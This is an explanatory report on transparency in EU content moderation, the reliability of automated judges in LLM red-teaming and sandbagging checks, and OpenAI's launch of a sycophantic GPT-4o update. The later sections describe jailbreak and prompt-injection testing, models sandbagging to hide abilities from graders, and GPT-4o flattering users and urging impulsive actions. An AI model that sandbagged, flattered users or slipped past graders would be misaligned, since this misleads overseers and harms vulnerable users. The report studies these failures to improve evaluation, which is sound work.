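Many decisions never reach the database, or are recorded there under another category. X reported taking 20.87 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains no X records of that kind. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on users' content but submitted about 170,000 records of them. Even if every label were accurate, the share of records labelled automated would not show how much of these platforms' moderation is automated.

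Pinterest's report and database records were among the most consistent of any platform's in 2023, when the report used the same three levels of automation as the database. In late 2025, Pinterest marked 99% of its records as having non-automated detection and a partially automated decision, while its new report showed very high levels of solely automated moderation. TikTok became more consistent, and its report and records now roughly agreed on the automated share, although the report still counted about 90 million more actions taken on TikTok's own initiative than the database did.

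The 2026 study could not establish the causes. Trujillo and colleagues thought separate teams at X might be preparing the two kinds of disclosure, because X's reports were much more detailed and coherent than its records. They asked the Commission for explicit definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation, and for automatic checks on files before publication. Such checks would catch a missing value or a wrong language code, but not a wrong label that fits the format.

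Comparing two disclosures from the same company can reveal a contradiction but not which figure is right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram et al., 2025) therefore proposes a second check. Regulators or approved researchers would use their right of access under Article 40 of the Act to obtain a platform's internal data, reconstruct the statements of reasons, and compare them with the ones the platform submitted. To test the automation field, they would need logs showing whether a person opened the post before the decision. Such logs are feasible, since Google already records in its child abuse reports whether an employee viewed each file.

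### Does a later accuracy check make a decision partially automated?

Meta's figures may reflect how it interprets "partially automated". In its 2023 reports, Meta said that its AI typically removes or demotes a post when the system's confidence that the post breaks a rule is high enough. It also said that human reviewers assess the accuracy of its automated systems against current content. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have called its decisions partially automated because of this later checking, but they do not cite an explanation from Meta.

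They disagree with this reading and think Meta should label at least some of its records "fully automated", because nobody was involved in the moderation action itself. They propose that platforms call a process fully automated if no person flagged or reviewed the particular post, account or group, even if people trained the software or check its accuracy.

The objection is persuasive. Every large moderation system has people who design it and look for mistakes. If their work made each decision partially automated, no platform would use the third label, and TikTok's records would have to change too. Under Baum and Laux's test, staff who check past removals are at most on the loop, because each removal takes effect whether or not they check it.

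Meta's apparent reading also puts very different processes under one label. Vargas Penagos describes a Facebook video of a May 2023 speech in Pakistan's parliament, which Meta's automated systems flagged 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One human reviewer found a violation and another did not, so specialists reviewed the video and left it up. If Meta had removed such a video in the EU, "partially automated" would have been a fair label. On the broader reading, Meta could use the same label for a post that software deleted before anyone at the company saw it.

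Meta marks no record in the database as fully automated, but it can apparently identify automatic removals, since its transparency reports count them separately. The tables that Sekwenz and colleagues compiled show the automated share of Instagram removals falling from 98% in the first report to 86% in the fourth. Much of the total was spam, which Instagram listed separately from the second report onwards and removed almost entirely by software. Without spam, the automated share was 82% in the second report, 79% in the third and 73% in the fourth.

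When the 2026 study combined partially and fully automated records, Facebook's database figures came close to those in its report. This suggests that Facebook's mismatch comes mainly from where the line between the two labels is drawn. X's mismatch is different because X denied using any automation.

Under the definition that Trujillo and colleagues propose, a platform would use the label "fully automated" if a matching bank removed a post. The user would correctly learn from the label that nobody had looked at the post, but an investigator would need another field to find the person who judged the original image.

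The label could also matter in law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Vargas Penagos argues that content moderation falls under this rule, but that the Digital Services Act provides a permitted exception by authorising automated moderation and adding safeguards. A decision labelled partially automated could still fall under the rule. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the automated score played a determining role in the outcome. A court following that approach would ask how much the reviewer influenced the decision.

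### Complaints to the platform

The Act lets platforms use software to remove a post without any human review, but it sets stricter rules for handling complaints. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after a decision, open both to users whose posts or accounts the platform restricted and to people who reported a post that the platform left up. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

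Article 20 does not specify how much work the staff must do. They might read every complaint and the post behind it, or supervise software that drafts thousands of replies. If checking a sample afterwards is enough for a removal to count as partially automated, a platform could argue that checking a sample of complaint decisions satisfies Article 20. The Act's preamble refers to human review where platforms use automated means, which favours the stricter reading.

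Little is known about how platforms handle appeals in practice. Vargas Penagos could not tell from Meta's 2023 reports whether people or software handled them. The standardised reports now include complaint outcomes, such as how many decisions the platform reversed, but a reversal does not prove that a person read the complaint.

Some platforms say that people review certain outside reports. Snapchat states that it uses no automated means to review notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national regulators have approved to report illegal content. Instagram claims to review all legal notices manually, though Sekwenz and colleagues found it unclear whether this covers everything that users report as illegal. Neither claim is about complaints against a platform's own decisions.

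Instagram has published an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4% and TikTok an error rate of 1.4%, but Sekwenz and colleagues warn that the two cannot be compared without a standard definition. An overturn rate also depends on which users appeal and how carefully reviewers check, so a low rate may mean accurate software or inattentive reviewers.

### Disputes that platforms did not answer

A user who loses an internal complaint, or does not want to rely on one, can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest.

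The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and then judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. If the disputed post is still online, the Centre may instead review it through the user's link.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre made more than 10,200 decisions in that time:

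- In 7,378 cases, or 72%, it issued a default decision.
- In 1,714 cases, or 17%, it reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform.
- In 1,193 cases, or 12%, it reviewed the content and agreed with the platform.

Platforms therefore lost 88% of the decisions, mostly because they had not supplied the evidence. Where the Centre saw the content, it disagreed with them 59% of the time. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this figure is not an error rate for moderation in general. Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* also notes that campaign groups submitted large batches of hate speech complaints.

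Suspended accounts were the main problem. The Centre received more than 14,000 requests about them and accepted over 5,000, but by the end of March 2026 it had obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those decisions. That rate may not be typical, since it covers only cases in which platforms cooperated.

Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms for the last post that led to a suspension. Some platforms replied that they could not find it, even though the user had provided the identifying details that the Centre and platforms had agreed on. Others sent something else, such as the text of the user's profile. In some cases, platforms argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes. The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational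 limitations".

The process can work when a platform cooperates. In March 2025 a user in Romania challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May. The Centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. YouTube sent no content during the Centre's first reporting period, from November 2024 to August 2025. According to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, the Centre could decide only 29 of the 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube has since sent some content, but the Centre says the share of cases in which platforms supply content has stopped rising.

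Default decisions already made up about two-thirds of the rulings against platforms in that first period, RTÉ reported. A default decision does not rule out human review of the suspension, because someone at the platform may have looked at the post during the internal complaint before the company failed to retrieve it or declined to share it. But without the post, the Centre cannot tell a careful human review from an automatic rejection.

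This gap affects much of Meta's moderation. In the second half of 2025, more than 75% of Meta's records for Facebook and Instagram concerned accounts rather than posts. Meta marked none of those account decisions as fully automated, and outside reviewers rarely received the content they needed to examine a suspension.

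## Who decides that an automated red-team attack succeeded

In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI model misbehave. The process is automated when other models write the attempts and grade the results. Researchers call the grader a judge, and it may be a classifier trained for the task or a general language model with written instructions. Published safety tests often report only a single percentage, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

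This rate depends on the tested model, what the testers tried, and what the judge counts as success, and readers can't learn the last two from the percentage alone.

### The choices behind one run

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a run by the security firm Dreadnode. One operator stated a goal in plain language, and an AI agent then carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. Dreadnode reported a success rate of 85%. "Automated" is a fair description of those three hours, but any such run depends on settings that somebody chose, or accepted as defaults:

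- The harms to test. Dreadnode's run had 68 goals, covering harmful content and bias. Its work on areas such as child safety was unfinished.
- The attacking model. Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because more cautious models refused to write some of the attacks.
- The target's settings, such as its instructions, the randomness of its replies and any extra safeguards around it.
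- The number of tries at each goal.
- The judge. Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5 again, so the same model wrote the attacks and graded them.
- The rubric, which tells the judge what counts as success.
- The cut-off, if the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no.

Help Net Security expects human reviewers to shift to sorting through hundreds of findings and deciding which are real risks and which are the automated judge's mistakes.

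The list of requests used to test a model can distort the result before any attack is run. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests that another team had based on AI companies' usage policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The other team had reported that attacks on two OpenAI models worked best in this category. When a model helpfully answers a harmless request, the answer is counted as a successful attack and raises the success rate, even though the model did nothing wrong.

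The choice of attacker can matter even more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, reports tests of whether hostile instructions in on-screen material could hijack the model while it operated a computer. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, supplied the automated attacker. Given 200 attempts at each goal, the original version succeeded at least once on 7% of goals, and a stronger version did so on 86%. Both figures are for the same model without extended reasoning or extra safeguards. Anthropic said it would use the stronger attacker from then on, because its previous model had already reached 0% against the original in one setting.

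### One try or many

Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.6's attack success rate was 20% with one attempt and 86% with 200. Anthropic labels the two figures clearly, but not every study does. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because it usually measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Researchers can raise it by allowing more attempts at each goal.

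In one published comparison, one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each request and graded the most promising one, but for the second they generated only one reply. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two methods could therefore have been equally effective on any single try.

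Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave the 160 requests from the other team's study, without any attack, to a model that had been among the safest in that study, and collected 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best attack in the other team's study had scored 88%, although with a slightly different judge.

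They conclude that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Success on a single try and success on the best of 392 tries do not meet this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its quantity, which depends largely on the judge.

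### What counts as harm

Researchers often don't define attack success themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 18 left it to the judge model, 23 gave none, and 23 adopted one from earlier work. Whoever wrote the original definition may therefore influence results in studies they know nothing about.

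Rubrics differ on whether an attack succeeds whenever the model does what the user asked or only if the output could cause harm. Wan and colleagues describe a model that responds to a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as a success, though a person might reasonably say that the headline could not hurt anyone.

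Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and counted 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's as successes. The rates from the judges' labels ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges labelled 918 responses as failures and 10 as successes. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the researcher found. The judges mostly agreed on obvious failures, which are little help in estimating how often the attacks worked.

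Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used safety judge, rated the older Llama-2 as more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%. The HarmBench classifier had missed most of the successful attacks on Llama-3, mainly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool had counted refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but a researcher who used only one of these judges could have been misled about which model was safer.

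The cut-off also had a large effect for one judge, which scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Published studies have used both cut-offs. Another judge scored from 0 to 10, and moving its cut-off made little difference because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

The hand labels also depend on a rubric. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as a success even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. They call their labels a reference point rather than the truth. The labeller sometimes could not tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

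### The same responses under two judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority label from three people on each of 596 responses. Precision and recall measure a judge's errors. Precision is the share of attacks the judge marked as successful that the human majority also marked as successful. Recall is the share of attacks the human majority marked as successful that the judge caught.

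Gao's figures imply that people counted about 270 of the 596 responses as successes, a rate of 45%. The HarmBench classifier has a recall of 0.974, so it counted about 263 of those 270. Its precision is 0.835, meaning those 263 were 83.5% of all the responses it counted, so it counted about 315 successes in total, for a reported rate of 53%.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small general language model, has a recall of 0.174, so it identified only 47 of the 270 successful attacks. Its precision is 0.940, so it labeled about 50 responses as successes in total, or 8% of them. One tester could therefore report that more than half of the attacks worked, and another that 8% did, from the same responses.

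| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes counted (approx.) | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision in the table, so a tester who checked only the successes it reported would think it was an excellent judge and would not find the 223 successes it missed.

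These numbers do not measure how well the judges that leading companies use perform. Gao tested small, freely available models with a single prompt and did not try to improve the wording, which may explain some of the low recall. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had built this set of responses to validate it.

### When the responses are harder to judge

The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses. It did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected 6,642 human labels on responses that several attack methods had drawn from four models. The study tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.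 The paper gives the average accuracy across judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Neither changing the cut-off nor combining the judges solved the problem. On some kinds of request, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

However, the title overstates the result for ordinary use. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that a separate judge had already counted as successes. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to a harder set of responses than a full run would contain. The study therefore also cannot show how many successes the first judge missed. Of the responses that judge did count, the paper lists 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but swaps their percentages. If the counts are correct, people agreed with the first judge 22% of the time.

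False alarms also favour attack methods that make more attempts. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request, and each is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards.

Many organisations never choose a judge, because their testing software comes with one. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source program that scans models for weaknesses. Most of its built-in judges follow simple rules, such as looking for certain words. Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack on three models, then used a language model to regrade the roughly 23,000 responses. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, including six categories where they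 differed on more than half of responses.

Erez and colleagues then used a third model to estimate which grades were right. It agreed with the built-in judges 72% of the time and with the replacement 89% of the time, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. They estimate that uncertainty about the judge could move a reported rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. The accuracy figures are approximate because the third model can also be wrong. It matched one researcher's labels on 93% of a sample of 200. The disagreement between the built-in judges and the replacement does not depend on the third model. When people run the program with its default settings, its developers have already decided what counts as a successful attack.

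### Errors that differ between models

Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a short formula. If α is the true success rate, then on average:

reported rate = recall × α + false alarm rate × (1 − α)

The false alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks work half the time on two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model's responses, the judge catches 90% of successes and has a 30% false alarm rate, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and has a 16% false alarm rate, so the measured success rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, since the attacks work equally often on both models.

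A judge can make more errors on one model than on others if that model has an unusual style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two different judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Researchers seldom report a judge's error rates separately for each model, so readers usually cannot tell whether a gap between two models' success rates is real.

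### The transcripts a researcher saw

Developers also use judges to decide which transcripts people should read. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether the model could help with dangerous work such as building biological weapons. Anthropic uses the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs, although for one threshold it relied mainly on a staff survey. The results would be misleading if the model were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability.

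To check Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from the final model, two versions from partway through training, and one without the usual safety training. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for signs of sandbagging and gave it a general score for anything concerning. If the sandbagging score was above zero or the general score was at least 3 out of 10, a researcher "manually reviewed the grader's responses". Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

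It would be true to say that a model graded the transcripts and a person reviewed the suspicious ones, but this summary omits that the model's scores determined which ones were suspicious. If the model wrongly gave a transcript low scores, the researcher had no reason to open it, so even a perfect reviewer could not correct the mistake.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 transcripts contained sandbagging. If the grader had a recall of 65%, like the best language model in Gao's test, the researcher would see 13 of them. With a recall of 17%, the researcher would see three or four. The researcher might then overlook some of these. Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable than the models Gao tested, and it had a different task, so neither figure is an estimate of its recall. Anthropic does not give an estimate. It also does not specify how many transcripts the grader flagged, whether anyone read a sample of the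 rest, or whether the researcher read whole transcripts or only the grader's comments.

Anthropic set a low bar for review, which reduces the risk of a miss but produces more false alarms. It also ran a check that did not depend on the grader, looking for tasks on which later versions of the model did worse than earlier ones. It found eight such tasks among about 200 and had explanations for six. The other two involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and Anthropic thought the declines were probably harmless. This check could catch sandbagging only if it began partway through training. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could "easily go undetected" if it never appears in the model's reasoning.

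Other parts of the system card rely on models even more heavily. To review behavior during training, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 summarize several hundred thousand transcripts and then score the summaries, so anything a summary left out could not affect its score. In a separate audit, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 conducted and graded about 2,400 test conversations with each model. Researchers wrote the starting scenarios and the grading criteria. For many of the criteria, they told the grader to disregard behavior that appeared only through an input method unavailable to Opus 4.6's users. This decision about what counts as a risk is defensible, and it affected the scores.

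Anthropic updates the audit's criteria for each generation of models. It grades all the models in one system card the same way, so scores within a card are comparable, but scores from different cards may not be. The scores are also averages, and Anthropic notes that a model giving detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party.

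In addition to the review of flagged transcripts, Anthropic says, experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts chosen in various ways. They also tested the audit on models they had deliberately trained to be dangerous. The audit and a human reviewer together identified models trained to sabotage the company, but the scores alone could not always separate a dangerous model from one that was merely unreliable. This is good evidence that the reviewer contributed to the audit, but it does not show how many cases the grader missed in the sandbagging check.

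### The case for automated judges

Having people grade every response is rarely practical. At one minute each, the 23,000 responses in the Garak study would take one person about ten weeks of full-time reading. Without automated judges, testers would try far fewer attacks and probably miss more weaknesses.

People also disagree with each other. In *Paved with True Intents*, a 2026 paper on safety classifiers, annotators labelled borderline requests as harmful or safe, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two language models with three people as graders on 80 examples. When scoring a model's final responses on a five-point scale, a model grader and a human grader gave the same score 86.7% of the time, while two human graders did so 84.3% of the time. By that measure, replacing one human grader with a model does not reduce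 agreement.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples. It cites earlier work in which people disagreed more often.

An individual can be quite consistent, however. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator relabelled 124 responses after an interval and gave the same answer for 93% of them. Measured against this annotator's labels, the study's automated grader had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. The grader gave five judgments on each response, and where they were split, it agreed with the annotator no more often than chance. A split is a useful sign that a person should review the response.

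Disagreement among people weakens the claim that human labels are the truth, but it doesn't make it acceptable for a judge to miss 83% of the attacks that most people consider successful. High average agreement with people doesn't show that a judge can detect successes, because if most attacks fail, a judge that labels every attack a failure will still agree with people most of the time. A consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, which is harmless for tracking a model's progress only if those mistakes stay the same as the model changes.

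### Checking and correcting the judge

The simplest fix is for testers to label some responses themselves and compare their labels with the judge's. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports this check for two judging tasks, using responses picked because they were likely to be difficult. The human labels matched the judge's on 91% of 80 responses to dangerous requests, and on 79% of 104 cases testing whether the judge could tell if a model had wrongly refused a harmless request. Labelling 184 responses takes a few hours and shows which of the two results deserves more trust.

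Testers can also use the labels to correct the rate. Gao suggests multiplying it by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this changes 53% to 44%, very close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changes 8.4% to 7.9%, which is slightly worse than no correction because, as Gao notes, multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not restore missed successes.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, deals with both kinds of error. It uses specificity, the share of failed attacks that the judge correctly rejects:

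estimated true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

With the values from Gao's sample, the formula gives 45% for both judges, as it must when the error rates come from the same responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which is a problem when a weak judge scores new responses. The denominator is about 0.81 for the HarmBench classifier, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B it is about 0.17, and the same error shifts the corrected rate by six points.

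The formula cannot help if the judge reports no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that handle transactions. The judge reported a defect rate of zero, and the corrected estimate was still zero or below, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. An attack success rate of 0% from an unchecked judge is therefore weak evidence of safety.

All these corrections depend heavily on who labels the sample. When *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* replaced the grader's labels with the annotator's wherever both existed, the attack success rate rose by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of harm, the annotators' relevant expertise, and the judge's prompt, version and cut-off. They also suggest reporting comparisons under more than one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues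 would add the judge's error rates for each model and attack method.

Some tests can avoid judging text. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in a web browser, a program checked whether each attack had achieved its aim. This works well for a concrete action, such as sending an email, but less well for deciding whether an essay is dangerous. People still have to decide whether to count successes by scenario or by attempt, and which attacks to include. With extended reasoning but no extra safeguards, attacks worked in 2.06% of scenarios and 0.29% of attempts. Anthropic excluded attacks that the model never encountered.

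If a judge selects which transcripts people read, testers can estimate how many cases it misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If a researcher read 300 of these and found no sandbagging, the rate among all the unflagged transcripts would probably be below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A set of 1,000 could still contain up to ten missed cases, and the estimate assumes that the researcher would recognise sandbagging on reading it. Testers could check that assumption by mixing in transcripts from a model instructed to sandbag, then counting how many the judge flags and how many the researcher recognises.

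## How OpenAI and Meta review product launches

A release gate is a check that a model or product is supposed to pass before launch. Some gates depend on test scores like the ones in the previous section, and others on a person's opinion. Companies often have several gates, and somebody has to decide what to do when the results conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had done well in tests but worried some of the staff who tried it. That spring Meta was replacing many of its human launch reviews with an automated system that relies on a form the product team fills in.

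### The checks on the GPT-4o update

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout, the company listed four kinds of check that it ran before launching a model:

- Offline evaluations. OpenAI scores the model on fixed sets of test material covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
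- Expert testing. Experienced staff spend time talking to the model and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations. These mostly test whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, and also cover high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. For its most advanced models, OpenAI adds red-teaming and tests for the risks in its Preparedness Framework, such as help with biological weapons.
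- A/B tests. A small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, their preferences between paired responses, and how they use the product.

Of the four, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as "blocking". It was also developing tests for false statements and deception, but mostly used them to track progress. An expert tester who disliked the model's personality could raise a concern, but this did not automatically stop a launch.

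### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those versions, users preferred responses from one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

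OpenAI says the offline scores also "generally looked good", but that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Neither names the person who made the final decision, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was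 overseeing the update.

OpenAI's process allowed either choice, so whoever decided had discretion. The company does not mention any failed blocking test, so it was free to launch, but no rule required it to launch a model because users liked it. People at OpenAI chose to give the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' opinions. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was to let those results overrule the "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). That is a fair summary of the result, although the tests had no power to overrule anyone.

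The choice looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. The testers' concerns were vague, and a company that stopped every launch because something felt off might release very little. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had raised similar concerns about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ignored a reliable warning.

### The missing test and the training signal

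Testers' impressions were almost the only warning because OpenAI had chosen not to include a test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

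Perhaps nobody at OpenAI considered a sycophancy test and decided against it, but people still chose which behaviours to measure, and therefore which ones could produce a bad score. A poor sycophancy score would have given the testers quantitative evidence for their side of the argument, though OpenAI might still have launched.

People also shaped the update through its training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses with several reward signals, and staff decide how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

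### What an A/B test can show

A/B tests are good evidence of what people do with a product. OpenAI's fixed test sets cannot show whether real users will like a model, and a few expert testers cannot represent hundreds of millions of people. But the A/B tests of HH had several weaknesses as evidence that it was safe to launch.

One weakness is that OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to help evaluate it in A/B tests. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a more flattering model, which the same users will then rate highly. High ratings in the tests can therefore confirm that the training worked without showing that the model is good for anyone.

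Return visits are also ambiguous, since users may come back because the chatbot is useful or because they have become dependent on it. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. People who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more, so this does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it is a reason not to treat more frequent visits as a sign that an update is harmless.

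Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. After a later launch, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. If an update made all seven much worse while most of the others enjoyed it, the average rating would still go up.

OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail. Adding those signals would help, but someone would still have to decide how much extra sycophancy to accept in return for higher user satisfaction.

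### The rollback

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem. The company completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April and spent the weekend monitoring user feedback and internal data. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday, 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

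OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced responses". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In another trade-off between performance and behaviour, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

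GG also shows a difficulty in designing a sycophancy test. If OpenAI had only checked whether each new model was more sycophantic than the last, it would have compared HH with a model that already flattered users too much.

### Promised changes and later launches

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, explain the known limitations of even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

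Results from the new tests appear in later launch documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that resemble real use, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

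OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both the training score and the published results, some of the improvement could come from the model learning which responses that grader scores well. The system card does not specify whether the graders were the same. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large improvement, but warns that training against it may eventually teach models to flatter people without those people noticing.

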